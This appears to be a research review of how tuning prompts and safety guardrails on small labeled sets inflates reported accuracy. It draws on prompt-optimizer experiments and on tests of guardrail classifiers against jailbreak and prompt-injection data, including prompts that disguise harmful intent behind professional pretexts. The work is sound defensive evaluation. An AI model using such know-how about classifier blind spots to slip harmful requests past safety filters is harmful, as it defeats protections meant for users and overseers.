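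With more data, a search can make real progress while still accepting some useless changes. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tested a procedure that repeatedly keeps the best of several updates to an AI agent. When the procedure used the same 2,000 items throughout, it accepted 75 updates that brought no real improvement, nearly 20% of the total, although the agent's final performance was still high. With 10,000 items, it accepted 71 such updates.

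Researchers' habits may also have helped. Recht and colleagues mention Blum and Hardt's idea that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements on the best result so far, so most scores don't influence later work. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this protection can weaken when developers follow several criteria at once, because a model that sets no overall record can still be the best on some combination of criteria.

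Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of random combinations of two models. On average across the benchmarks, the gap between reused and held-out scores exceeded about 4 points in a tenth of the trials when the attacker learned only of new overall records. That threshold rose to about 8 points when the attacker saw the results on every task for each submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks. A safety team that tracks recall and false positive rate for each category of harm gets similarly detailed feedback. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development.

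### Correct rankings and correct scores

Much of the reassuring evidence concerns which model is better, and a test set can rank models correctly even when every score is wrong. Suppose three policies have measured recalls of 94%, 91% and 88% on the forum's golden set, but their true recalls are 84%, 81% and 78%. The moderators would correctly choose the first. But if they had promised to catch at least 90% of violations, they would launch a policy that doesn't meet the target. They would expect it to miss 60 of every 1,000 violating posts, and it would miss 160.

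Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out the possibility that reuse raised every model's score by the same amount. Such an increase wouldn't change the rankings or slopes. Fregonara and colleagues found a nearly uniform increase when they tuned every design on the test set.

The increase is uniform only if every candidate is tuned the same way. On MRPC, the language model XLNet beat another model, ALBERT, when both used validation tuning and when both used test tuning. But ALBERT with test tuning scored 85.7%, ahead of XLNet's 84.8% with validation tuning. A safety team makes the same unfair comparison if it spends weeks tuning a new policy on the golden set and then compares it with an existing classifier that nobody tuned on those posts.

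Rankings are also less reliable on a single small set. Fregonara and colleagues ranked designs by their averages over 30 runs, each with a different test set of at least about 500 examples. Roelofs and colleagues did not analyze changes in rank on Kaggle because chance alone can reorder submissions with nearly equal scores. If two policies' scores differ by one or two posts on a golden set of 100, their order could easily reverse on another 100 posts.

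## Experiments that compare tuned prompts with fresh examples

The benchmark and Kaggle studies mostly involved trained models and test sets of hundreds or thousands of examples. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 are closer to a policy team's situation. In most of them, a language model rewrote a prompt using a few dozen labeled examples, and the researchers then scored the original and rewritten prompts on examples not used in the rewriting.

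Scoring both the original and the tuned prompt on both sets makes the comparison fairer. Nobody tuned the original prompt on either set, so its two scores differ only by chance, for example because one set happens to be easier. If the tuned prompt beats the original by 12 points on the tuning examples and by 5 on fresh ones, the estimated inflation is 7 points, whichever set was easier.

### Seventeen rewritten prompts

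In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models on five kinds of task. GPT-5 had up to three attempts at each prompt. Before each attempt, it saw every example in a working set of about 20 to 60, including the smaller model's wrong answers. From the second attempt on, it also saw every validation example that its last edit had fixed or broken, but it never saw the test examples.

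Seventeen of the 19 runs ended with a rewritten prompt. On average, these prompts gained 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 on the test examples, about two-thirds as much. The results varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Model | Validation examples | Validation gain | Test examples | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 25 | +12.0 | 49 | −2.0 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 25 | +20.0 | 49 | +2.0 |
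| Following instructions | GPT-4o-mini | 19 | +15.8 | 42 | +4.8 |
| Following instructions | GPT-4.1 Mini | 14 | +14.3 | 42 | +23.8 |
| Removing private details | GPT-4o-mini | 30 | +13.3 | 38 | +10.5 |
| Removing private details | GPT-4.1 Mini | 30 | +23.3 | 38 | +26.3 |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4.1 Mini | 32 | +6.2 | 30 | −3.3 |
| Exam questions, average of ten runs | Both | 22–25 each | +2.9 | 63–66 each | +2.6 |

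The hearsay task is the most like content moderation because the model applies a written rule and answers yes or no, in this case on whether a statement counts as hearsay under the US rules of evidence. This task also had the most inflation, at 14 and 18 points.

With sets this small, no single row is reliable. One answer changes the score by 2 points on the hearsay test and by 7 points on the smallest validation set. Across the 17 runs, the gap between the two gains has a standard deviation of about 8 points, so the average gap of 2.7 points has a standard error of about 2. The average inflation could be close to zero or as high as 6 or 7 points.

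Teams usually keep the rewrite with the highest validation score, which would probably inflate results more than these runs did. In eight of the runs, the software returned the last rewrite instead of the highest-scoring one. For instruction following with GPT-4o-mini, the second rewrite scored 68.4% and the third scored 52.6%. The software returned the third, for a gain of 15.8 points, while a team that kept the second would have reported a gain of 31.6 points.

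### How much of the gain survives

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used a much larger fresh set in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. Their agent searches a collection of documents and writes a report with citations. A report scores zero if its answer is wrong. Otherwise, its score depends mostly on whether the citations work, are relevant and support the claims. An optimizer called GEPA rewrote the agent's instructions based on its work on 24 training tasks and comments on each part of the score. GEPA kept the version that scored highest on 24 validation tasks, and the researchers then tested that version on 500 tasks about other topics.

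On a 100-point scale, the best of six rewrites gained 20.2 points on the validation tasks and 7.9 on the fresh ones. One repeat of the whole process gained 29.0 points on validation tasks and 13.0 on fresh ones, and another gained 14.7 and 11.2. All three gains on fresh tasks were statistically significant. Validation scores alone would have correctly shown that the instructions had improved, but would have overstated the improvement by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6.

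Luck in choosing the winner could explain much of the excess. In the first run, the change in score had a standard deviation of about 32 points across tasks, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5. Picking the highest of six scores with errors that large can inflate the result by as much as 8 points.

In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned on even fewer examples. Their optimizer, BudgetAPO, normally scores every prompt on the same "slice" of 10 to 25 examples. It proposes two rewrites based on up to three failures at a time, and keeps a rewrite only if it scores higher than the current prompt on the slice. In four runs they describe in detail, the optimizer accepted 11 of the 62 rewrites it tried.

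| Task | Gain on the slice | Gain on fresh examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine facts from several passages | +24.5 | +18.3 |
| Writing with exact word counts and positions | +26.1 | +9.0 |
| Following many formatting rules at once | +6.2 | +0.9 |
| Writing Python functions | +9.5 | +2.0 |

In the formatting run, the optimizer proposed exactly the same prompt twice. The prompt scored 76.6% the first time and 82.0% the second, because the model's replies vary from run to run. The software accepted the second copy as an improvement. Rerunning an unchanged prompt therefore produced 5.4 of the 6.2 points gained on the slice.

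The next table compares the three experiments.

| Experiment | Examples used to score candidates | Average gain on them | Average fresh gain | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra and Mahmud, 17 prompts | 14–32 | 7.9 points | 5.2 points | 66% |
| Lumer and colleagues, three runs | 24 | 21.3 points | 10.7 points | 50% |
| Liu and colleagues, four runs | 10–25 | 16.6 points | 7.6 points | 46% |

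Half of a safety team's measured gain may still overstate the real improvement. Many of these experiments began with an almost empty prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", so a rewrite could make large real gains by adding basic instructions. A detailed policy already contains those instructions, so the real improvements still available are probably smaller, and inflation may make up a larger share of the measured gain.

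Inflation was lower when the researchers only chose among prompts they had written in advance. Li and Long tested this on Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 categories. They prepared 64 recipes for building a prompt, with different instructions and different ways of selecting and ordering labeled examples. They repeatedly drew a random set of validation questions, picked the recipe that made the fewest errors on them, and scored that recipe on at least 512 other questions.

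| Validation questions | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average inflation, Qwen2.5-7B | 5.7 points | 3.9 points | 2.3 points | 1.6 points |
| Average inflation, GPT-4.1-mini | 5.2 points | 4.2 points | 2.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Inflation exceeded in 5% of draws, Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2 points | 10.7 points | 7.1 points | 4.5 points |

The recipe chosen for Qwen using 64 validation questions got about 89% of new questions right, compared with 63% with no examples in the prompt. If the 64 recipes had been equally good and their errors independent, the best score would have been about 9 points too high. The actual inflation was a quarter of that, because some recipes really were better and different recipes tended to fail on the same questions. Choosing the instructions, then the selection method, then the arrangement of examples, with four options at each step and the same 64 questions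 throughout, inflated the score by only 1.5 to 1.9 points. Earlier scores influenced later choices, but the options never changed and nobody wrote a new prompt in response to an error.

### Gains that vanish on fresh examples

In the hearsay run with GPT-4.1 Mini, the rewritten prompt raised the validation score from 19 to 24 correct out of 25, but raised the test score only from 35 to 36 out of 49, fixing seven answers and breaking six. The hate-speech prompt that Madras and colleagues tuned for accuracy also lost nearly all of its gain on test data.

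The prompt's wording showed no warning signs, and a policy expert looking for narrow exceptions might well have approved it. Its main part is a six-step procedure that checks whether there is a statement, whether someone made it out of court, what it is supposed to prove, and so on. It reads like a summary of the law and has no exceptions for particular cases. Most of the other prompts didn't copy their examples either. Mitra and Mahmud searched all 19 final prompts for eight-word sequences from the datasets and found only a stock mathematical phrase and an answer template.

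In an earlier hearsay experiment, Mitra and Mahmud tested the effect of giving the optimizer the examples used for the final score. Without access to the 64 test examples, the optimizer raised the number of correct answers from 44 to 47 (73%). With those examples as feedback, the number rose to 61 (95%) after only two rounds of rewriting. They ran each condition once, so the exact difference is uncertain, but 14 extra correct answers is a large effect.

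Li and Long produced overfitting even more directly, by putting validation examples in the prompt. They invented labels whose meaning a language model could not guess, and compared prompts that included 0, 2, 4 or 8 of these examples. Prompts with more validation examples scored higher on the validation set and lower on held-out examples. In a control experiment with invented categories that were easy to understand, every prompt got every example right on both sets, so choosing among the prompts could not inflate the score.

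A policy team creates the same leak as these prompts if it quotes golden posts in the policy as worked examples and then scores the policy on those posts.

However, copying answers into a prompt doesn't always inflate the score much. Training questions and their answers made up nearly half the text of the research agent's best instructions. Lumer and colleagues found a gain of 9.0 points on those questions, about the same as the 7.9 points on fresh tasks. The agent already got the answer right about 92% of the time, so most of the room for improvement was in its citations, which the list didn't help with. A safety classifier's score depends entirely on its labels, so a similar list would probably help it much more.

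Tuning with feedback on individual examples can also cause little overfitting. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tuned prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented symbols. The optimizer had 30 training examples and saw three at a time. After 100 rewrites, accuracy on the training examples was about the same as after the first ten. When the researchers replaced the correct answers with wrong ones, the tuned prompts didn't lead the model to give those wrong answers, and test accuracy didn't fall significantly.

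Melcer and colleagues concluded that the rewrites mostly added general advice, such as reasoning step by step, and seldom drew on any particular question. In the hearsay experiment, GPT-5 received all its working examples at once, which may have made it easier to fit a prompt to them. A policy expert who reads every error on a golden set can likewise fit the rules to that set.

### Rewrites that lower fresh accuracy

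Mitra and Mahmud repeated the last two rounds of the hearsay run with GPT-4o-mini ten times. In five repeats, they showed GPT-5 which examples its last edit had fixed or broken. In the other five, they showed it only which working examples the current prompt got right or wrong. Validation accuracy rose by an average of 4.8 points in the first group and 2.4 in the second, while test accuracy fell by 5.3 and 5.7 points. All ten repeats started from the same first rewrite and used the same examples, so they are closer to one independent case of harm than to ten.

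A validation set can also fail to distinguish a good rewrite from a bad one. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) studied a system that decides whether evidence supports a claim. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat with different roles discuss the claim, and a fixed rule combines their votes. An optimizer read the system's failures and rewrote the roles' instructions in seven ways, using 24 development examples and 30 more for internal selection. Ji then compared the results on 120 fresh examples.

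| Version | Correct on 24 development examples | Accuracy on 120 fresh examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 15 | 53.33% |
| Skeptic's instructions revised | 16 | 59.17% |
| Domain expert's instructions revised | 16 | 50.83% |

Both rewrites got one more development example right than the original. On 120 fresh examples, their scores differed by 8.34 points, and the worse one scored 2.5 points below the original. That loss could be noise, because repeated runs of the original instructions varied by about 3.3 points. The better rewrite's gain is also uncertain, because it was the best of seven on those examples and its lead is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the seven comparisons. It gained 5.0 points on a second set of 120, which is better evidence because Ji hadn't used those examples to choose it.

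Liu and colleagues give a rough idea of how often tuning makes a prompt worse. They ran BudgetAPO and five other optimizers on seven benchmarks with five models, three times each. In 484 runs the optimizer produced a new prompt, and about one in five of those prompts scored more than a point below the original on the test set. The share was 13% for BudgetAPO, and 27% and 30% for the two methods that always return a new prompt. With 150 to 200 test examples per run, some of these losses are due to chance. But the original prompt was only five words long, so it should have been easy to improve on.

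Withholding detailed feedback didn't close the gap between gains on validation and gains on fresh tasks. Lumer and colleagues compared an optimizer that received comments on each part of the agent's score with one that received only the total. They ran each version twice and tested the results on 120 fresh tasks. With detailed comments, the agent gained an average of 11.8 points on validation and 7.5 on fresh tasks. With only the total, it gained 4.0 points on validation and lost 2.1 on fresh tasks. Two runs are too few to establish that giving only totals causes harm, but the result suggests that a safety team should keep reading its errors, as long as it measures improvement on different examples.

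### Finding good prompts or blocking bad ones

Many optimizers accept a rewrite only if it scores better on a validation set. This could help by blocking rewrites that make the prompt worse, or by picking out an unusually good one from several candidates.

Melcer and colleagues separated these effects on logic puzzles that ask which characters are telling the truth. In 40 runs, each rewrite replaced the previous prompt without any check. In the other runs, the optimizer wrote between one and five candidates each time, with 15 runs for each number, and kept the best candidate only if it beat the current prompt on 50 validation examples.

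Validation brought no significant improvement with one candidate, when it could only block a bad rewrite. With five candidates, test accuracy was significantly higher than without validation. Accuracy also tended to rise with the number of candidates, although the relationship was weak. On this task, the benefit seems to have come mainly from finding good prompts. But trying more candidates also inflates the chosen prompt's validation score, so a team would still need other examples to measure that prompt's accuracy.

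Melcer and colleagues found no consistent benefit from validation. However, most of their comparisons had only five validated runs, and they calculated that each main comparison had about an 18% chance of detecting even a large effect. Validation may well have a benefit that they couldn't detect.

Liu and colleagues checked whether prompts that did well on BudgetAPO's slice kept their lead on fresh examples. For each of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark, they took 9 to 13 prompts from one run and scored them on 40 fresh examples. The slice was somewhat useful for choosing a prompt, as the optimizer's choice beat the average candidate in 24 of the 35 cases, with a median lead of 1.7 points. It was a poor guide to how the candidates ranked. The median correlation between their order on the slice and on fresh examples was only 0.20, where 1 would mean the same order. Some of the disagreement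 comes from noise in the fresh scores, since a score on 40 examples can have a standard error of nearly 8 points.

Reusing the slice may even have helped the optimizer choose between prompts. When Liu and colleagues drew new examples at every step, the average test score fell from 71.6% to 70.2%. Comparing two prompts on the same examples removes some of the noise, which would explain the drop. However, nearly all of the drop came from one of the seven benchmarks, and on the other six the two methods differed by no more than 0.2 points on average.

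### Prompt length as a warning sign

The rule narrowing described in *TextReg* should also make prompts longer. The research agent's instructions partly fit that pattern. They grew from about 1,070 words to 3,610 in the best version, and nearly half of the final text was the useless list of answers. The optimizer then tried two longer versions (about 4,040 and 4,340 words), and both scored lower on validation.

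But the 3,610-word version was also clearly better than the original on 500 fresh tasks. To find out which text mattered, Lumer and colleagues removed the memorized answers and kept the general rules, such as giving each claim its own citation. On 100 fresh tasks, the shortened version gained 4.7 points and the full version gained 8.3. That difference was not statistically significant, so the general rules may account for most or all of the improvement.

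BudgetAPO's prompts had a median length of 204 words, compared with 39 for another optimizer, MIPROv2, and they had the highest average test score of the six methods. Length alone is therefore a weak sign of overfitting. A better test is to delete a passage and see whether accuracy on fresh examples changes.

Melcer and colleagues did this with one of their best prompts for the logic puzzles. Of its eight main sections, one stood out for its effect on accuracy. It told the model that the puzzles always have definite answers, so it should never settle for "unknown" too early. That claim is false, since "unknown" is sometimes correct. But the instruction raised the score because the model answered "unknown" too often, and "unknown" was rarely the correct answer.

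Fresh puzzles from the same source wouldn't reveal this shortcut, because "unknown" is just as rare among them. The better rewrite in Ji's experiment also worked by changing when the system gives a definite answer. It fixed seven of the 120 fresh examples, and in all seven the original had left the answer undecided, which counted as an error. A policy prompt could likewise score higher by flagging more posts if half the posts in its golden set are violations. The gain would carry over to a fresh set with the same mix, but not to a forum where violations are rare.

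### From these tasks to safety policies

None of these experiments followed policy experts as they revised a safety policy against a golden set, so none measured how much inflation human editing produces. The hearsay and evidence tasks most resemble this work in form, because each requires a yes-or-no decision under a rule. Studies of guardrails built with automatic optimizers are closer in subject matter.

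People who edit rules by hand could overfit less or more than the optimizers did. An expert knows what the policy is meant to ban and can reject an edit that corrects a post's classification for the wrong reason. But Mitra and Mahmud told GPT-5 not to reuse the situation in any example and to prefer abstract rules. A policy team may have no such instruction, and may feel obliged to write an exception for every error that a manager notices. It may also keep editing for months, whereas most of these optimizers stopped after a few rounds.

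The experiments also report accuracy or an overall score for the rewritten prompts, so they don't show whether recall becomes more inflated than the false positive rate.

A safety team could use the same design to measure how much tuning inflates its own reported accuracy. It would randomly split its labeled posts in two, let the experts read only one half while editing the rules, and score the first and final drafts on both halves. With 100 posts in each half, the estimate would still be uncertain by several points. Averaging the results over a dozen policies would give a much better estimate of how much of a typical gain is real.

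## What published tests of safety classifiers show

Few of the many published tests of safety classifiers check a tuned set of rules against fresh examples from the same source. Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026) did so in *Lattice*. Their system writes guardrails for a chatbot, each a policy prompt about one area of harm. GPT-4o-mini applies the guardrails to a conversation, and the system flags the conversation if any guardrail is triggered.

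### Guardrails tuned on 100 conversations

The conversations came from ProsocialDialog, a public collection with safety labels. Broadhurst and colleagues left out ambiguous cases, then took 100 conversations about social situations for tuning and 652 others of the same kind for testing. Half of each set was harmful. Lattice then went through these steps up to ten times:

1. Simulate. For each labeled conversation, the system invents a user, plays out a three-turn conversation, and checks whether any guardrail flags it.
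2. Score. It compares the flags with the original labels and calculates F1.
3. Edit. It broadens guardrails that missed related harm, narrows those that flagged harmless conversations, and writes new ones for harm that no guardrail covers. It also deletes unused guardrails and merges similar ones.
4. Keep or revert. It keeps the new guardrails only if F1 is at least as high as the best so far.

The last step means the best recorded score can never fall, even if the guardrails get worse at judging new conversations. The simulated conversations also vary between rounds, so the same guardrails can get different scores, and a useless edit can be kept by chance.

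Lattice started with 23 guardrails, which had an F1 of 82%. By iteration 7, it had merged them into six, with an F1 of 93%. On the 652 held-out conversations, F1 was 91%. Broadhurst and colleagues took the 2-point gap as a sign of some overfitting.

We need the sampling error of both scores to interpret the gap between them. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f), where r is recall and f is the false positive rate. On the tuning set, r has a standard error of 2.8 points and f has a standard error of 4.2 points, so F1 has a standard error of 2.4 points. The counts in the table follow from the reported precision and recall.

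| | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged | F1 | Standard error of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning set | 48 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 93% | 2.4 points |
| Held-out set | 303 of 326 | 34 of 326 | 91% | 1.1 points |

The held-out score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the true F1 of these six guardrails is probably between 89% and 93.5%. That would make the reported score of 93% between 0 and 4 points too high.

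The average inflation from this method is even less certain, because a different 100 conversations would have given a different tuning score. The gap between the two scores has a standard error of √(2.4² + 1.1²), or 2.6 points, so its margin of error is about 5 points. A 2-point gap is therefore consistent with no average inflation and with an average inflation of 5 points.

The tuning score comes from simulated conversations, which can differ from the originals and no longer match their labels. If the held-out conversations were scored as written, the simulation also affects the gap between the two scores and could make the inflation look smaller or larger than it is.

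Broadhurst and colleagues report a held-out F1 of 91% ± 1%, a narrower margin than the 2 points calculated above. They ran the guardrails five times on the same 652 conversations, so their interval measures how much GPT-4o-mini's answers vary between runs, but not how much the score would change with different conversations. They also report an F1 of 48% ± 0% for a simple keyword filter, which gives the same answers every time. With sampling error included, the filter's margin is about 6 points.

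The held-out score is still good evidence that tuning helped. It is 9 points above the first guardrails' score on the tuning set, more than sampling error can easily explain. But the first guardrails were never scored on the held-out set, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

One published guardrail shows signs of having been fitted to particular examples. It covers illegal and unsafe behavior in general, but also mentions bringing weapons to school, underage vaping, and unauthorized activities in correctional facilities. These details probably came from individual tuning conversations. They may do no harm, but they are unlikely to help with many other conversations.

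Twenty runs of Lattice on different random samples of 100 conversations would reduce the margin of error for the average gap from 5 points to less than 2. The held-out set was only a tenth of the available social conversations. One run took 46 minutes and cost about $20, so twenty would cost only about $400, plus the cost of scoring the results on the remaining conversations.

### A gain scored on the conversations that shaped it

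In a second experiment, Lattice adapted its guardrails to 100 conversations about ethics. A general safety prompt flagged eight conversations that the guardrails had passed. Lattice generated 24 adversarial variations of those eight and made five edits, and F1 rose from 86% to 93%.

The paper says it checks edits on a "held-out evaluation split", but its pseudocode calculates F1 before and after the edits on the same deployment conversations, and reverts the edits if the score falls. The paper lists only three datasets: the 100 social conversations for tuning, the 652 for testing, and the 100 about ethics. By that account, the conversations used to measure the 7-point gain were also used to find the gaps and decide whether to keep the edits.

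If half of the ethics conversations were harmful, correcting six or seven missed ones would produce the whole gain, so the eight that prompted the edits could account for all of it. The edits may also work on other conversations about ethics, but the experiment didn't test that. Broadhurst and colleagues describe this stage as fully unsupervised, but calculating F1 requires labels.

### Searching 48 configurations without a final test

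Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tried to stop a chat model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, from giving harmful answers by choosing from a fixed list of guardrails instead of editing them. Abdulkadir wrote four optional safety instructions and combined them with three filter settings (off, mild and strict), for 2⁴ × 3 = 48 configurations. He tested each one on 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreak prompts (attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules) and 50 harmless prompts.

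Abdulkadir also tried a faster search, using optimization software to run 24 trials with only 10 prompts of each kind. Abdulkadir then scored the five best configurations on the full sets of 50. They did about as well as the best ones from the complete search, which Abdulkadir took as evidence that the fast search works.

However, both searches were judged on the same prompts, so a configuration that happened to suit those 50 malware requests would look good in both. No unused prompts remained to check whether it was really better.

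With sets this small, luck could explain much of the difference between configurations. The model gave harmful answers to 48% of the malware requests with no safety instructions and no filter, and to 38% with the strict filter. If all 48 configurations had a true rate of 45% and the correlation between their errors was 0.8, the lowest measured rate would still average about 38%.

The filter results also look noisy. The "strict" filter blocks an answer if a classifier gives it at least an 80% chance of being harmful, while the "mild" one blocks at 50% and so, despite its name, blocks more. Yet without added instructions, the measured malware rate was higher with the mild filter (44%) than with the strict one (38%). Random variation in the model's answers could easily produce this difference of three requests out of 50.

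Fresh prompts alone wouldn't solve every problem with this test because, as Abdulkadir acknowledges, the same classifier filtered the answers and judged whether they were harmful. If it fails to recognize some kind of malware, it lets the answer through and then scores it as safe.

### Writing policies from web research

A team can avoid fitting rules to labeled examples by drawing the rules from other sources. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that starts with a one-sentence definition, such as "content that promotes or glorifies violence". A language model writes search queries, extracts rules from the web pages it finds, removes weak or redundant rules, and sorts the rest into sections. It does this three times, looking for gaps in the policy each time.

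Wu and colleagues tested the policies on a public OpenAI moderation dataset with five categories of harm. They set aside five examples per category for validation and used the rest for testing. The table shows the average F1 for two small models that applied the policies.

| Instructions given to the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence definition | 75.2% | 81.0% |
| Six labeled examples | 70.7% | 74.1% |
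| Policy from web research | 79.2% | 83.1% |

The web-research policy scored higher than the definition in eight of the ten combinations of model and category, and slightly lower in the other two. Because nobody revised the rules to fix errors on the test examples, rule tuning should have inflated these scores very little. Wu and colleagues compared a few design choices, such as the number of research rounds, by their scores on the harassment category, so choosing among them may have caused some inflation.

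Avoiding labels lowered performance in a second test, in which the system replaced sections of an advertising company's expert-written policy one at a time. Average F1 across four categories was 85% with the expert sections, 75% with the web-research sections, and 69% with one-sentence definitions. The gap between the expert and web-research sections was largest for misleading financial claims (83% versus 60%). Wu and colleagues explain that this category depends on the company's own rules, which are hard to find on the web.

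Some of the experts' lead could also come from having refined their policy on similar ads. Checking this would require knowing which ads they had seen and comparing their policy's accuracy on those ads with its accuracy on others.

### Large drops on new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. The table gives the accuracy of nine of them. The last column gives an estimate of how much each model's accuracy would have dropped if only the mix of harmful and harmless prompts had changed and its accuracy on each type had stayed the same.

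| Model | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop | Drop from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 points | 5 points |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 points | 2 points |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 points | 24 points |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 points | 20 points |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 points | 2 points |
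| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 points | 14 points |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 points | 13 points |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 points | 2 points |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 points | 0 points |

The mix of harmful and harmless prompts affects the comparison because 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B passed 97% of harmless prompts but caught only about 22% of the harmful ones in the public set. If it had kept those rates on the new prompts, its accuracy would have fallen from 51% to 27%, close to the 25% that Young measured. Young described Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the model that generalized best, but most of its small drop in accuracy also came from the change in mix.

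Qwen3Guard was about equally accurate on harmful and harmless public prompts, so its drop needs another explanation. Its accuracy also varied by only 1 point across seven prompt templates, so the choice of template probably didn't cause the drop.

One possibility is contamination, meaning the model was trained on the test examples or close copies of them. Many of the public jailbreak prompts had been circulating since 2022 or 2023, so developers could easily have included them in training data. Contamination raises a score much as rule tuning does, but through the model's training instead of the policy's wording, so it can happen even if the policy's authors never look at a test example.

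The new prompts were also harder. In one public prompt, the user asks for a script that secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers. In one new prompt, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. Young designed many of the new prompts to hide harmful intent behind a plausible professional reason. Young also acknowledged a possible bias toward attacks expected to succeed.

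Even a classifier with no contamination would probably do worse on the vendor question. It might also follow a different policy that allows the question. Young's annotators agreed closely on their labels, but their definition of harm may not match each model's. Young notes that contamination can't be proven from these results and that distribution shift could also explain the gap.

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, found similar drops while developing a small, fast classifier that detects attacks on chatbots. They compared successive versions on 50 examples generated by a language model, then tested some of those versions on 200 JailbreakBench prompts, half of them harmful.

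| Classifier | F1 on 50 generated examples | F1 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardNet-v3 | 87% | 67% | 20 points |
| GuardNet-E2′ | 87% | 67% | 20 points |
| GuardNet-E, the final version | 92% | 71% | 21 points |
| protectai-v2, from another developer | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The final version's F1 of 92% involved tuning on the same examples used to score it. Its F1 was 77% at the default threshold of 0.5 and reached 92% only at a threshold of 0.65. It was also the best of eight versions with published scores on those examples. If all eight had been equally good and their errors independent, picking the best would have added about 5 points. Choosing the thresholds could have added more.

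But the two test sets also contain different kinds of prompts. GuardNet-E's AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell from 0.947 to 0.747, so the threshold can't be the whole explanation. The 71% on JailbreakBench uses the best threshold for those 200 prompts, yet it is only slightly better than the 67% a classifier would get by flagging everything.

The drop in protectai-v2's F1 to zero is harder to interpret. Neves and colleagues saw it as evidence that the classifier had memorized public examples. But protectai-v2 is designed to detect prompt injection, where an attacker inserts instructions to take control of a language model. JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are mostly direct requests for harmful content, which such a detector may rightly ignore. The zero also can't be the classifier's best possible F1, although the paper's table labels it that way. A threshold low enough to flag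 every prompt would give an F1 of 67%.

A classifier's performance can drop sharply on data from a new source, even without rule tuning. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets to train simple classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. In one example, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on held-out prompts from datasets used in training. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the combined AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, scores were 8 to 16.5 points lower on unseen datasets than in cross-validation.

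New prompts from the datasets used in training caused no drop in that example, so the loss came from the change of dataset. Fomin found that a prompt's dataset could be identified from the activations about 97% of the time. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could often get the answer right by recognizing the dataset.

These tests are useful to a company that expects new kinds of attacks, but they don't show how much rewriting rules to fit a golden set inflates reported accuracy.

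### A test that would isolate rule tuning

Researchers could isolate the effect of tuning by randomly splitting posts into a tuning group and a reserved group, as suggested earlier for a team's own posts, and scoring the first and final drafts of the rules on both groups. All the posts would need to come from one source and be labeled by the same experts under the same instructions.

The random split avoids the problems in Young's and GuardNet's comparisons. Both groups would have, on average, the same mix of harmful and harmless posts and the same share of difficult cases. If some of the posts were in the language model's training data, they would be equally likely to fall in either group. Contamination could still inflate both scores, but it shouldn't create a gap between them. Close copies of a post would have to stay in the same group, because a narrow exception written for one copy would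 also work on the other.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *The Safety Operator* for instructions to a chat model. They split 300 pairs of harmful and harmless requests into training, selection and test groups, matched by type and difficulty. An optimizer then added text to a one-sentence safety instruction for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. The researchers looked for versions that made the model less likely both to comply with harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones.

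When the added text had to be fairly readable, 65 versions improved both rates on the selection group, but only 31 of them (48%) did so on the test group. The groups were closely matched, so a change in content is unlikely to explain why the other 34 failed. Selection and random variation are more likely causes. The 48% figure is less certain than it looks because the 65 versions came from a small number of optimization runs, and many were probably near-copies. It also measures only how often improvements carried over, not how many points the selection scores were inflated by.

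No published study seems to have used this design to measure inflation in safety policies that experts wrote and tuned by hand. Lattice's first experiment used fresh examples from the same source, but software wrote the rules. The users who tested Promptimizer refined their own filters, but the study was about personal preferences, and each user supplied the labels. Wang and colleagues also chose the tool's basic prompt structure for its test performance on a public toxicity dataset, so that dataset could no longer serve as an independent test.

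Some companies already have what they need for such a study. Pinterest, for example, could set aside part of each golden set before its engineers start tuning. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest already draw validation samples at random, because samples chosen for convenience can give inaccurate error rates for a classifier.

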